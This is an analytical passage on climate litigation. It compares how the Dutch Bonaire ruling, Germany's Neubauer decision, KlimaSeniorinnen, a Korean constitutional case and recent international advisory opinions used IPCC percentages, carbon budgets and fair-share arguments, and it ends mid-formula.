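Dutch emissions fell by about 18 percent between 1990 and 2019, from roughly 220 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent to 180 million, according to the national inventory that the Netherlands files with the UN. The European Commission reported a fall of about 24 percent for the European Union.

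| | Emissions in 2019 (1990 = 100) | Left in 2030 after cutting 55% from 1990 | Left in 2030 after cutting 43% from 2019 | Stricter target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 82 | 45 | 46.7 | 55% from 1990 |
| European Union | 76 | 45 | 43.3 | 43% from 2019 |
| Point where the two are equal | 78.9 | 45 | 45 | Neither |
| Invented country whose emissions rose by 10% | 110 | 45 | 62.7 | 55% from 1990 |

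So the court's tentative finding does not hold for Dutch domestic emissions if the base year is the only difference. A 43 percent cut from 2019 is about 53 percent below 1990, and the Climate Act aims for a slightly larger cut, by roughly 4 million tonnes a year. The finding does hold for the EU, also by a small margin, because EU emissions had fallen further than Dutch emissions by 2019. Including land use, as both 2030 targets do, does not reverse either result.

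The law firm Houthoff, in *The Hague District Court orders the Dutch State to adopt stricter emission* (2026), explains the finding differently. It says the Dutch target is presumably too low because emissions were significantly higher in 2019 than in 1990. Emissions were actually lower in 2019. If they had been higher, the target based on 1990 would be much stricter than one based on 2019, because a percentage cut from a high 2019 level leaves more emissions, as the last row of the table illustrates. The judges did not use Houthoff's argument.

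They had a better one, which was that the global 43 percent covers all emissions, including those from international flights and shipping, while the Dutch target leaves these out wholly or in part. If emissions from fuel sold to international ships and aircraft in the Netherlands stay constant until 2030, anything above about 8 million tonnes a year would use up the 4 million tonnes to spare. International flights alone accounted for about 12 million in 2019, and ships refuelling at Rotterdam and other ports for considerably more. On this wider count the court was right, and the Netherlands would miss 43 percent unless the two sectors also cut their emissions by roughly a third. But counting a ship's fuel in the country where it refuels is only a convention, and it adds a lot to the total of a country with Europe's largest port. UN reporting rules exclude fuel for international ships and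 aircraft from national totals.

Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) identifies the base year as one of two fundamental points in the judgment, and notes that the European Climate Law defines the 55 percent target against 1990. But the base year alone does not make a target weak or strong. A court only has to convert one figure into the other, and here the conversion favours the state.

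The ruling against the state does not depend on this comparison, because the judges assessed Dutch climate policy as a whole and several of their criticisms involved no IPCC percentage. The 2030 target was not binding, and the state had no concrete set of measures for 2030 to 2050. The government's own assessment agency put the chance of reaching the 2030 target at less than 5 percent, which the state did not dispute. The court also found that the state had discriminated against the islanders by protecting them from climate change later and less systematically than people in the European Netherlands.

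### No order to cut faster

Greenpeace wanted far more than 43 percent. According to Houthoff, its main demand was net zero by 2030, or at least a 95 percent cut from 1990. Its fallback demands included net zero by the end of 2031, a carbon budget of 448 million tonnes from January 2024, and net zero by 2040. It argued that the Netherlands had to limit itself, at a minimum, to an equal per-person share of the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C.

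The judges agreed that developed countries had promised to do more than the minimum, but not that the extra effort had to be faster cuts at home. A state could instead help other countries reduce emissions or adapt, so cutting its own emissions no faster than the agreed percentage does not by itself violate human rights. The court took the minimum from the UN texts and left any further effort to the political process.

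The court confirmed this two months later. Its order referred to Article 4(1) of the Paris Agreement, and Greenpeace asked the judges to correct this to Article 4(4), the paragraph on developed countries. The state did not object and also thought the court had meant 4(4). In *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2026:6407* (2026), The Hague District Court refused, explaining that it had meant the general standard for all parties and not the "fair share" standard for developed countries.

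### Disclosing the remaining emission space

The judges also faulted the state for not saying clearly how much the Netherlands could still emit within the global budget for 1.5°C. The state pointed to European instruments such as emissions trading, but the court replied that these would cover only about 80 percent of Dutch emissions from 2027 and that they did not quantify emissions after 2030. The court also noted a September 2023 warning from the Ministry of Finance that the country would exceed its remaining carbon budget within two years.

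Greenpeace asked for a national carbon budget. The judges found no rule requiring the state to use that method, so they ordered it to "provide insight" into its remaining emission allowance and left the method open. Calculating the allowance requires a temperature limit, a probability and a rule for dividing emissions among countries. The court did not choose these, so the state will have to choose them or at least reveal what it has been assuming. A later claimant could then test the national target against the government's own figure.

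How much the state must disclose is open to argument. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an academic blog on international law, the order requires the state to explain clearly how Dutch emission space relates to the global carbon budget. The court's reasons support that interpretation, but the order itself mentions only the "(remaining) emission allowance for the Netherlands". A government that wanted to disclose little might rely on the order's wording.

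The January judgment was also inconsistent about the deadline. In their reasons, the judges called six months reasonable for this disclosure, but their order set a single period of eighteen months. When Greenpeace pointed this out, the judges admitted an error in the text of the reasons but held that eighteen months was correct.

### An order to legislate, without a percentage

The central order gives the state eighteen months to put binding emission targets for the whole economy into national law, with intermediate targets and pathways up to 2050. The targets must comply with what governments have agreed in the UN, including the decisions at Glasgow and Sharm el-Sheikh. The Hague District Court explained that Dutch judges may order the state to achieve an objective but may not dictate the content of legislation, so the order contains no emission figure of its own.

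The *Urgenda* order was easier to check than this one, which requires going to the UN decisions, accepting the court's view that the global 43 percent cut is a minimum for developed countries, and settling which emissions count. Houthoff asks whether the state can still cut emissions by less than 43 percent. It probably cannot if the judgment survives on appeal, since the reasons are explicit about the lower limit. Houthoff also expects that the state will almost certainly have to raise its 2030 target, but this does not follow for domestic emissions. The government could keep its target of 55 percent below 1990 levels, make it binding, and use the conversion above to show that it satisfies the UN figure. It would still need targets for the years after 2030 and a credible way of meeting them.

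### The appeal

The government announced its appeal in April 2026 in a letter to parliament, citing "weighty (legal) reasons" (Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei, *Kabinetsaanpak Klimaatbeleid*, 2026). It still had to comply in the meantime, because the district judges had made the order enforceable at once. In July, Quell reported in *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling* (2026) that an investigation by the broadcaster NOS had found the government was not taking the required measures. When a member of parliament asked about this, the climate minister agreed that the state must obey court orders and that complying with this one was urgent (Van Veldhoven-van der Meer, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Teunissen over het niet voldoen aan*, 2026).

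The state had also asked the Court of Appeal in The Hague to suspend the order on emission targets. On 24 November 2026 the court refused, except for aviation and shipping. According to Nieuws.nl's *Hof* (2026), a news agency report, the court made the exception because Greenpeace had deliberately made no claim about those emissions, so the district judges should not have included them in the order. The rest of the order remains in force, and the state must have binding targets in law by 28 July 2027, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*.

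The exception lets the state leave out aviation and shipping for now, and these were the best reason to think that the Dutch target fell short of 43 percent. On the remaining emissions, the state's 55 percent target slightly exceeds the minimum when both are measured from the same base year. The ruling decided only whether the state must carry out the order while the appeal is pending, so no higher court has yet reviewed the 43 percent minimum. On 4 December, the Dutch government informed parliament of the ruling and the next steps in the appeal (*Klimaatzaak Bonaire*, 2026).

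### The lowest figure that governments had endorsed

In all three cases, the parties largely agreed that the danger existed. The courts used the IPCC percentages to set the minimum emissions cut in each case. The percentages also supplied the wording of the orders in *Urgenda* and *Klimaatzaak*, but only indirectly in the Bonaire case.

In each case, the judges chose a low figure that governments had already endorsed. In *Urgenda*, it was the bottom of a range. In the Belgian case, it was a joint European target, lower than the claimants wanted. The 43 percent in the Bonaire case came from the middle of a scientific range, but it was a world average, which is low for a rich country that had promised to do more than average.

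Endorsement by governments mattered at least as much as agreement among scientists. The IPCC never recommended 25 percent for the Netherlands or 55 percent for Belgium. Scientists supplied figures for the world or for groups of countries, governments adopted them, and judges then held individual governments to the least demanding version. Courts that take this approach don't have to choose a theory of fairness, but they catch only states whose targets are very weak. A government that pledges slightly more than the minimum is safe on that point, even if most principles of fair sharing would require much more.

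## What did constitutional and international courts do with carbon budgets?

The percentages in the Dutch and Belgian cases came from UN texts and European law. Claimants in Germany and Switzerland also used national carbon budgets. A budget is closer to the physics than a percentage but easier to attack, because it combines choices about temperature, probability and fair share in a single number.

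### The German budget of 6.7 gigatonnes

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), usually called *Neubauer* after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, unanimously decided four complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019. The act required a 55 percent cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 and set annual emission amounts for each sector until then. For later years, it said only that the government would set declining annual amounts by decree in 2025. The complainants, many of them young and some living in Bangladesh and Nepal, argued that these provisions were not enough.

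The German Advisory Council on the Environment, a group of experts that advises the government, had already calculated a national budget of 6.7 gigatonnes of CO2 from 2020 onwards. The council started from the IPCC's global figures for a 67 percent chance of staying under 1.75°C, which it chose as its reading of "well below 2°C", and gave Germany 1.1 percent, its share of the world's population. Two of the complaints used a budget of 3.465 gigatonnes.

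The judges compared the council's budget with the act. The emissions the act allowed each year up to 2030 added up to about 7 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases. CO2 makes up about 88 percent of German emissions, so the act allowed a little over 6 gigatonnes of CO2 by 2030. That would leave less than 1 gigatonne of the council's budget, enough for barely another year at the emission levels expected in 2031. International flights and shipping, which the act did not count, would reduce the remainder further.

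### Too uncertain to prove a breach

The court nevertheless did not strike down the 2030 target, and its reasons differed under each of two duties.

The complainants relied mainly on the state's duty to protect life and health. German courts find a breach of that duty only if the state has done nothing, if its measures are plainly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall far short of the goal. The carbon budget mattered little to this claim. The judges accepted that the 2030 target might suit a limit of 2°C better than the Paris goal, but they thought flood defences, cooler cities and other adaptation might still protect people in Germany well enough. They also pointed out that the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C does not say that warming must stay below that level. The report compares the risks at 1.5°C and 2°C, and how much warming to allow is a value judgment.

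The budget's uncertainty was decisive under Article 20a of the German constitution, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for future generations. The court read this as a duty to act on climate change. It took the temperature limit from the Climate Change Act, which names the Paris goal as its basis. Parliament may change that goal, but only openly, and until it does, the court will hold it to the goal it chose. To test the emission amounts, the judges also needed a limit in tonnes, and for that they turned to the Advisory Council.

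The judges called the council's method sound but its result too uncertain to serve as an exact benchmark. The IPCC had warned that the global budget could be 400 gigatonnes larger or smaller because of uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions, with a further 250 either way for past warming and 250 for gases other than CO2. Germany's 1.1 percent share of 400 gigatonnes is 4.4, so the first uncertainty alone could put the German budget anywhere from 2.3 to 11.1 gigatonnes. The act's 6 gigatonnes would far exceed the lowest figure and fall well below the highest. The judges also noted that equal shares per person was one of several possible ways to divide the global total. Since the act would nearly exhaust the council's budget but not exceed it, they found no breach.

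The federal government had gone further and argued that the uncertainties were too large to draw any conclusions. The court rejected this. It accepted that Article 20a contains no formula for Germany's share, but held that this does not make it permissible "for Germany's required contribution to be chosen arbitrarily". It also observed that the true budget could just as well be smaller than the estimate. Where the harm may be irreversible, parliament must take into account even indications that fall short of proof, if they are sufficiently reliable. The IPCC's estimates met that condition, so parliament had to consider them, though not as a precise limit.

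### The same figure and the freedom of later generations

The complainants won on a different argument. Most activities still cause CO2 emissions, directly or indirectly, and as the budget runs out the constitution will require the state to restrict those activities. Every tonne the law allows now brings those restrictions closer. The judges treated the act's emission amounts up to 2030 as already affecting the complainants' freedom after 2030, and required the state to show that this effect was proportionate. They held that one generation may not use up most of the budget while doing little to cut emissions if that leaves the next with drastic cuts.

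The estimate of 6.7 gigatonnes was good enough for the freedom claim. To find a breach of Article 20a, the judges would have had to conclude that the permitted emissions exceeded the budget. The freedom claim required only a serious risk that very little of the budget would be left, which an estimate can show even if it is wrong by several gigatonnes. Even with a larger budget, Germany would have to start in good time to avoid severe restrictions, and a smaller one would make early planning more important. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to regulate the targets after 2030 in more detail. That order made sense whether the estimate was too high or too low, whereas an order to cut emissions by a higher percentage before 2030 would not have.

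In *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, Buser (2021) considers the operative part of the decision rather limited and attributes this to uncertainty about the national budget. That description is fair, but the order's political effect was much larger. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target from 55 to 65 percent, although the court had let the old target stand. It also added a target of 88 percent for 2040 and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

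### Who may sue over a danger to everyone?

Older women are at particular risk in heatwaves. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a Swiss association of older women and four individual women brought a case to the European Court of Human Rights after the Swiss courts had refused to examine their complaints. The European court does not accept lawsuits on behalf of the general public, and climate change affects everyone, so the judges first had to decide who could bring a climate case.

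In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights set a very high threshold for individual applicants. A person must face high-intensity exposure to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for individual protection, and none of the four women who applied qualified.

The rule for associations is easier to meet. An association must be lawfully established in the country or entitled to act there. Its statutes must dedicate it to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, and it must be genuinely qualified to act for them and representative of them. It does not have to show that any of these people could have sued alone. The court thus avoided the *Osman* requirement of an identifiable victim, and it stressed that it did so because of the special features of climate change.

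### Switzerland's reply that no agreed method existed

Neither Switzerland nor the governments that intervened challenged the IPCC's findings. The court took it as fact that climate change seriously threatens human rights, that states know this and can act, that the risks would be lower if warming were limited to 1.5°C, and that the world was not doing enough to stay within that limit.

The court nonetheless refused to test Switzerland directly against the Paris temperature goals. It considered it obvious that a global aim cannot by itself show whether one country has complied with the Convention, because each state has to define its own path to carbon neutrality. It looked instead at how the state had gone about the task. National authorities must have due regard to the need to:

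- set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify the emissions remaining until then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method
- set intermediate targets that can, in principle, meet the overall goal
- provide evidence of whether they are meeting the targets
- keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence
- act in good time and consistently

The court assesses these points together, so failing one of them does not automatically violate the Convention.

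Switzerland had failed to meet several of the Strasbourg court's requirements. Its law required a 20 percent cut in emissions by 2020, although in 2009 its own government had said the science required industrialised countries to cut 25 to 40 percent. This was the IPCC range from *Urgenda*, but the judges used it only to show that Switzerland had fallen short of its own government's assessment. Average emissions from 2013 to 2020 were only about 11 percent below the 1990 level, so the country missed even the weaker target. Voters rejected a revised law in 2021, and when the court considered the case, Swiss law had no target for 2025 to 2030.

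Switzerland had no carbon budget either. Its government cited a 2012 policy paper to argue that there was no established method for calculating a country's share, and it was right that no method had been agreed. It also said its own climate policy was similar to setting a budget.

The judges were not convinced that a country could have an effective climate framework without quantifying its emission limits in some way. They noted that the IPCC had stressed the importance of carbon budgets, and said that Switzerland's pledges under the Paris Agreement could hardly make up for the lack of a budget. They also found the reasoning in *Neubauer* convincing and pointed out that the European Climate Law provides for indicative budgets.

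The Swiss argument would have been strong against a court that wanted to impose a carbon budget, but it was much weaker as a defence for having none. A government that plans a path to net zero by 2050 has implicitly decided how much it will emit on the way, so it can be expected to know the total, even if other countries would calculate their shares differently.

Assuming equal emissions per person from 2020, the association estimated the Swiss budget at 0.44 gigatonnes of CO2 for a 67 percent chance of staying under 1.5°C. Switzerland has about 0.11 percent of the world's people, and the estimate is that share of the IPCC's global budget of 400 gigatonnes. Under the country's planned cuts, the Swiss budget would run out around 2034. The court described this estimate but did not adopt it as the limit, and it expressly left open the parties' dispute over studies critical of Swiss policy. It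 found a violation of Article 8 without saying how much Switzerland may emit, what percentage it must cut or which method it should use.

### South Korea: no standard for 2030, no targets after it

The Constitutional Court of Korea drew an even sharper distinction in August 2024, when it ruled on four joined cases with 255 complainants, including dozens of young children and one fetus. Korean law required emissions to fall by at least 35 percent between 2018 and 2030, and a government decree raised the figure to 40 percent. The country had also promised carbon neutrality by 2050, but the law contained no figures for 2031 to 2049.

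Baek and Ahn (2025) explain in *2020Hun-Ma389, 2021Hun-Ma1264, 2022Hun-Ma854, 2023Hun-Ma846 (Consolidated)* that the judges asked whether the state had provided at least a minimum of protection, judged by scientific facts and international standards. They upheld the 2030 target because they found no agreed legal or objective standard for deciding whether it was sufficient and saw no evidence that it was inadequate. They did not call the target good, and even accepted that the planned path of reductions was not ideal, because early cuts are better than late ones.

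The court ruled differently on the missing targets for the years after 2030. The government pointed out that it had to review its targets every five years. The court thought this gave too little protection, because a government could keep making short-term plans and leave the hardest cuts to people who are now too young to vote. Without some quantified target for those years, the law did not provide even the minimum protection, and the court told parliament to amend it by 28 February 2026.

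Five of the nine justices also objected to how the government had calculated the 2030 target. It counted gross emissions in 2018 but subtracted the carbon absorbed by forests and other sinks in 2030, which makes the cut look larger. Gross emissions in 2018 were about 728 million tonnes, and the 2030 target was about 437 million tonnes net, a fall of 40 percent. If the 41.3 million tonnes absorbed in 2018 are also subtracted, the starting point is about 686 million tonnes and the cut is roughly 36 percent. The justices called the method deceptive, an objection that rested on arithmetic rather than on disputed climate science or a theory of fairness. But the Korean constitution requires six votes to find against a law, so they were one vote short of condemning the target on this ground.

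Parliament missed the deadline, partly because of political instability and elections. The government promulgated the amended law on 8 September 2026, according to *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)*, a case summary by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. The law requires emissions to fall by 53 to 61 percent by 2035, by 69 to 80 percent by 2040 and by 84 to 90 percent by 2045. International IDEA considers the order implemented and says the upper end of these ranges fits a 1.5°C pathway.

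The law's lower figures appear to come simply from a straight line between 2018 emissions and zero in 2050. By 2035, 17 of those 32 years have passed, so emissions would be down 53 percent. The same calculation gives 69 percent for 2040 and 84 percent for 2045. All three match the law's lower figures, and the calculation requires neither a carbon budget nor a view about Korea's fair share. But International IDEA reports that the court wanted the new targets to reflect scientific facts, international standards and the country's fair share. A government that aimed only for the lower end would have filled the gap in the law, but it might have trouble showing that it had done what the court asked.

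### Three advisory opinions on science and pledges

Three international courts gave advisory opinions on climate change between May 2024 and July 2025. National courts can rely on such opinions even though they are not binding. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave the first, at the request of a commission of small island states. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights published *Advisory Opinion OC-32/25* in early July 2025 at the request of Chile and Colombia, and the International Court of Justice answered a request from the UN General Assembly later that month.

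All three courts relied on the IPCC for the facts. The law of the sea tribunal held that the best available science on climate change is found in the IPCC's works, "which reflect the scientific consensus", and noted that no participant had challenged the reports' authority. The International Court of Justice recorded the participants' agreement that the reports are the best available science on the causes, nature and consequences of climate change. The Inter-American Court used them extensively, while also giving weight to local and Indigenous knowledge. Because states accepted the main findings, the judges didn't have to decide what to do if experts were seriously divided. The opinions therefore strongly support using an undisputed assessment, but offer much weaker support for the view that a court needs one.

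The courts gave the 1.5°C limit different legal weight. The law of the sea tribunal treated it as one of the things a state must consider. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to take "all measures" necessary to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution, and the tribunal held that such pollution includes greenhouse gas emissions. States must determine those measures objectively, considering the science and international rules, in particular the 1.5°C goal and the timeline for reaching it. It added that science alone does not determine what is necessary. The Inter-American Court treated 1.5°C as a starting point for national targets and warned that even this much warming would endanger many people.

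The International Court of Justice went furthest. It called 1.5°C the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal" under the Paris Agreement, although the treaty itself only commits them to "pursue efforts" towards it. The judges reasoned that later conference decisions, such as those at Glasgow and Dubai, showed how the parties had agreed to interpret the treaty. Science informed those decisions, but governments made the figure a legal standard by adopting it, much as they had with the range in *Urgenda*. In 2021 the German court had still treated a limit of 1.75°C as legally permissible, a choice that a government would find harder to defend today.

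Warming is now expected to exceed the stricter goal of 1.5°C temporarily, so national pledges can together pass the court's test only if the test allows such a breach. The court didn't specify how far above the limit warming could go, or for how long.

The three opinions mostly agree on whether a court can review a state's choice of pledge. The law of the sea tribunal applied a "stringent" standard of due diligence, adjusted to each state's capabilities, and held that a state does not satisfy the Convention just by complying with the Paris Agreement. This could matter a good deal in practice because the Convention makes dispute settlement compulsory, with some exceptions, so one party might be able to bring another before a court or tribunal over its emissions without first getting its consent.

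The Inter-American Court was more specific about national targets, which it said states must write into binding law with deadlines and make as ambitious as possible given their past and present emissions, capacity and circumstances. The International Court of Justice limited states' discretion under the Paris Agreement. It also found that customary international law obliges all states to prevent significant harm to the climate, so a state cannot escape that duty by leaving the treaty. A state that complies with the climate treaties fully and in good faith probably meets the customary duty too, though the court did not make this automatic.

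A judge who follows these opinions can ask whether a government used the current science, considered its own responsibility and capacity, and went further than its last pledge. None of the three courts published a national carbon budget or a formula for deriving one. A judge can therefore easily criticise a pledge that comes with no explanation, but will find it harder to criticise one with a detailed, self-serving explanation, because the judge still has to say what is wrong with the principle of fairness the government chose.

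### What happens when a state produces its own measure

Judges have moved from assessing state action against an existing carbon budget towards requiring the state to supply a measure. In 2021, the German court tested a statute against a budget that an expert council had already calculated. Three years later, the Strasbourg court found that the state's failure to produce such a figure was part of the violation, and the Korean court condemned the absence of targets while leaving the existing one alone. The Hague court ordered the Netherlands to disclose its remaining emission allowance.

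This avoids much of the difficulty over scientific and moral disagreement, because the government has to choose the assumptions. The weakness is that it can choose assumptions that suit it. Switzerland is the best test so far, and the results are mixed.

In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament responded to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment by declaring that the country was already doing enough. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Implementing KlimaSeniorinnen* describes the government's position as resistant. But Switzerland also adopted new climate legislation and submitted figures. In September 2025 the Committee of Ministers, reviewing Switzerland's compliance with the judgment, strongly welcomed the new framework and noted that Switzerland had quantified, "by a method of its choice", the future emissions that correspond to its measures and timetable.

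That wording seems to allow the government to calculate a total by adding up the emissions its own plan permits. Such a total cannot show that the plan is too weak, because the plan determines it. Swiss CO2 emissions, for example, were about 44 million tonnes in 1990 and 35 million in 2020. For a rough calculation, suppose they fall to 34 percent below the 1990 level by 2030, 75 percent below it by 2040 and zero by 2050, with straight lines in between.

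| Period | Average emissions per year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2030 | 32 million tonnes | 0.32 Gt |
| 2030–2040 | 20 million tonnes | 0.20 Gt |
| 2040–2050 | 5.5 million tonnes | 0.055 Gt |
| Whole path | | about 0.58 Gt |

The result quantifies future emissions, and the plan complies with it perfectly. The association's budget of 0.44 gigatonnes instead starts from a temperature limit and a rule for dividing emissions, and emissions under the same plan exceed it by about 30 percent.

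Greenpeace International's *Communication in accordance with Rule 9.2* (2025), filed jointly with the Climate Litigation Network and 32 other organisations, argued that Switzerland's method still did not provide the carbon budget the court required. The judgment can support either side. It refers to a "remaining carbon budget", which suggests a limit derived from outside the plan, but it also allows an equivalent method in line with "national and/or global" commitments. The Committee's reading is defensible, but it makes the requirement much easier to meet than the campaigners had hoped.

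Even this kind of total has some use in court. If Switzerland plans to emit 0.58 gigatonnes, it is claiming about 0.14 percent of the 400-gigatonne global budget for 0.11 percent of the world's people. A claimant can ask the government to justify the difference, and a government that has published the total can no longer say the calculation is impossible. The German court's point about arbitrary choice then applies. A judge can see that a state has given no reason for its share without knowing what the correct share is.

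The Committee kept the case open and decided to return to it in 2026. It invited Switzerland to make sure that its courts could hear climate cases and to consider setting up an independent body to monitor its climate policy. The association, Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, made further submissions in its *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2026). In August, Averchenkova (2026) sent the Committee *National climate advisory bodies*, which gives lessons on how to design an independent monitoring body. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* lists the supervision as unfinished.

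## Are these figures findings of science or choices of value?

In 2015 the district judges in *Urgenda* called the 25 to 40 percent range "scientifically proven". Mayer thinks they were wrong, and that the mistake let the Dutch courts avoid explaining the most important part of their decision. The figure depends on a temperature limit and a rule for sharing emissions, which somebody has to choose, and a court that enforces the figure should be able to say who chose them.

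### Mayer's case against a ready-made figure

The 2°C temperature limit came from European Union proposals in the 1990s, and other governments gradually adopted it. Scientists could describe the damage at each level of warming, but calling one level "dangerous" means weighing that damage against the cost of preventing it.

Even an agreed limit does not produce a single budget. The Paris Agreement does not say when the limit applies, whether warming may exceed it for a while, or how to measure "pre-industrial" temperatures. Claimants have used this freedom differently. Those in the Dutch case *Urgenda* and in a Canadian youth case both started from a limit of 450 parts per million of greenhouse gases. The Dutch claimants relied on the IPCC's 2007 report, which gave an even chance of staying under 2°C at that level, while the Canadians relied on a later report that put the chance at two in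 three. In a French case, the claimants called for a cut that would leave world emissions at about 33 gigatonnes a year in 2030, but used 40 gigatonnes elsewhere.

The IPCC has also never recommended a way to divide the effort among countries. Mayer points out that its scenarios describe plausible futures without promoting any. The Dutch Supreme Court nonetheless held that the range for developed countries as a group applied "in principle" to each of them. State practice does not support applying the same range to each country. Under the Kyoto Protocol, national targets differed by as much as 18 percentage points in the first round of commitments and 23.5 in the second. The absolute targets in countries' first Paris pledges ran from 9.8 to 75 percent, though this comparison is rough because the base years differ.

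Looking at what governments do would not settle the matter for a judge either. New Zealand's High Court thought a 30 percent cut from 2005 levels by 2030 looked fair beside the targets of five other developed countries, which ranged from 25 to 36 percent. The comparison left out Norway and Switzerland, which had each promised to cut by about half. A government's own past policy is also useful evidence, but if courts turned every policy into a binding minimum, governments would have a reason to promise less.

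The International Court of Justice has since made the first part of this argument less important. Although 1.5°C began as a political choice, a judge can now treat it as the goal the parties agreed on. The court did much less to answer the objection about dividing the effort.

### Was the Dutch result luck?

Mayer also accuses the Dutch courts of relying on an outdated report from 2007. The IPCC had published a new assessment in 2013 and 2014, before the first *Urgenda* judgment. It suggested that 500 parts per million would give about the same chance of staying under 2°C as the 2007 report had given for 450. The difference mattered because the air already held about 454 parts per million by 2017. The Court of Appeal set the newer projections aside because they allowed for large-scale removal of CO2 from the air later in the century.

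The judges' worry was reasonable, since nobody could be sure the technology would work at that scale. But choosing not to count on it is a judgment about how much risk to run, which supports Mayer's broader claim even if the judges chose correctly.

In 2015 the Netherlands reported that its emissions were 11 percent below the 1990 level and that existing measures would bring the cut to 18 percent by 2020. A 25 percent cut was still feasible, but 40 percent, the top of the range, hardly was. The courts did not ask whether a range from 2007 was still achievable eight years later. Mayer concludes that they arrived at a realistic target "by luck, rather than design".

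Some of the other available figures would have changed the result. The Bali decision cited IPCC pages that covered more than one concentration level, with cuts from 10 to 40 percent. A court that used the bottom of that wider range would have found that the Netherlands had already done enough. In 2012 governments adopted the Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, which aimed for developed countries to cut their combined emissions by at least 18 percent over 2013 to 2020. The Netherlands was on course for a cut of about that size.

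Still, "luck" is too strong. The district judges chose 25 percent, the bottom of the range, to leave the state some discretion, and that choice also made it less likely that they would issue an order the state could not carry out. The government had once planned to cut emissions by 30 percent. The judges can fairly be criticised, though, for not explaining why this range counted and the others did not.

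### Weighing fairness openly

Mayer thinks that a judge who finds that a duty exists must apply it rather than refuse the case, and that if no rule gives the answer, the judge should look openly for a fair and reasonable one. Lawyers call this equity *infra legem*, or using fairness to apply a vague rule without overriding a clear one. International courts have done this for decades in disputes between countries over sea boundaries.

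When courts draw a sea boundary between two countries, they start with a provisional line, if possible one on which every point is equally far from both coasts. They then move the line if an island or the shape of a coast would give one side far too much. Finally, they check that the areas are not badly out of proportion to the lengths of the coasts. Courts have received more than two dozen such cases since 1969, about half by agreement between the countries, although one scholar predicted in the 1970s that this reliance on fairness would discourage governments from going to court.

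In a climate case, the provisional line would be an equal percentage cut for every developed country. The judge would set it between the cut the temperature goal requires and the cut states are likely to achieve with their announced measures. The judge would then adjust it for the country in question, considering its wealth, technology, renewable energy sources, population growth and past emissions.

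This leaves the judge to choose how much weight to give the temperature goal and how much to give announced measures. Suppose the goal requires a cut of 43 percent and the measures would deliver 10 percent. Weighting them equally gives a cut of 26.5 percent. The result is 32 percent if the goal gets twice as much weight as the measures and 21 percent if it gets half as much, before any adjustment for the country's circumstances.

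The maritime boundary cases are also a less helpful model than they first appear. Judges made those results predictable partly by refusing to consider each country's wealth or population, whereas the climate treaties require them to consider differences in capacity. Both countries in a boundary dispute are usually in court, but a climate judge normally hears one government and must form a view on what all the others should do. Starting from equal percentage cuts is also a form of grandfathering, because countries that have emitted more would keep larger shares of future emissions.

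Mayer accepts that climate cases are much harder and suggests that a court may sometimes do better to state some principles and send the parties to negotiate. The proposal's main advantage is that a losing government can see which considerations counted and contest them on appeal. Its main risk is that a judge who admits to weighing fairness is easier to accuse of making policy. In the United States, under *Baker v. Carr*, that admission could be enough to end the case.

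### A minimum instead of an exact answer

Maxwell and colleagues accept that no formula gives a country's exact share, but don't think a court needs one. The legal test is reasonable care, so a judge can find a pledge unreasonable if it falls outside the range anyone could defend as the country's minimum share, even without knowing which pledge would be best. They propose seven standards for a national plan.

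| The plan should | What a court can compare it with | Does the court need a number from outside the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for a limit of 1.5°C | The goal governments have agreed | Yes, and governments have supplied it |
| Reflect the country's fair share, given equity and the best science | Studies that divide the global effort | Yes, and experts dispute it |
| Set a date for carbon neutrality, well before 2050 for developed countries | The plan itself | Only to judge whether the date is early enough |
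| Be internally consistent | The state's own long-term target | No |
| Become more ambitious over time | The previous pledge | No |
| Not rely excessively on removing CO2 from the air | Estimates of how much removal is realistic | Yes, to say what is excessive |
| Be detailed enough to show how the cuts will happen | The plan itself | No |

A court could apply the standards on consistency, progress and detail to almost any danger for which a state has a long-term goal. Whether the state is doing enough depends mostly on the fair-share standard, and Mayer's most serious objections are to that standard.

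Some pledges do fall below a whole range. *Staying within Atmospheric and Judicial Limits* (2022), a book chapter on how judges can assess climate policy, describes a complaint that Torres Strait Islanders brought against Australia before the UN Human Rights Committee. Australia planned to cut emissions by 26 to 28 percent between 2005 and 2030. The country's own Climate Change Authority, a statutory body that advises the government, had recommended 45 to 65 percent and called this fair and feasible. A government would find it hard to dismiss that range as campaigners' arithmetic. (In 2022 the Committee found that Australia had done too little to protect the islands from climate change, but it did not set an emissions target.)

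### Fair-share studies as evidence

Whether a pledge lies outside every defensible range depends on who decides what is defensible. Rajamani, Jeffery and colleagues (2021), in *National ‘fair shares’ in reducing greenhouse gas emissions within the principled framework*, tried to settle this using international environmental law. They drew on more than 40 studies and kept only the approaches they considered compatible with the law's principles. They excluded grandfathering and approaches that put the cuts where they are cheapest. The second exclusion is open to argument, since IGSD (2023), a memorandum on fair-share methods, cites an earlier classification that counted cost-effectiveness among four common principles of equity.

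For each country, Rajamani and colleagues used the 5th to 95th percentiles of the results as the range. They found that if every country emitted the most its range allowed, the world would emit 63 gigatonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2030, two to three times as much as the Paris goal permits. This is a serious problem for the idea of a minimum, because every government could pass the test in its own courts and together they would still miss the goal by a wide margin.

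The study closed this gap by moving every country down its range by the same fraction:

E = T − p × (T − S)

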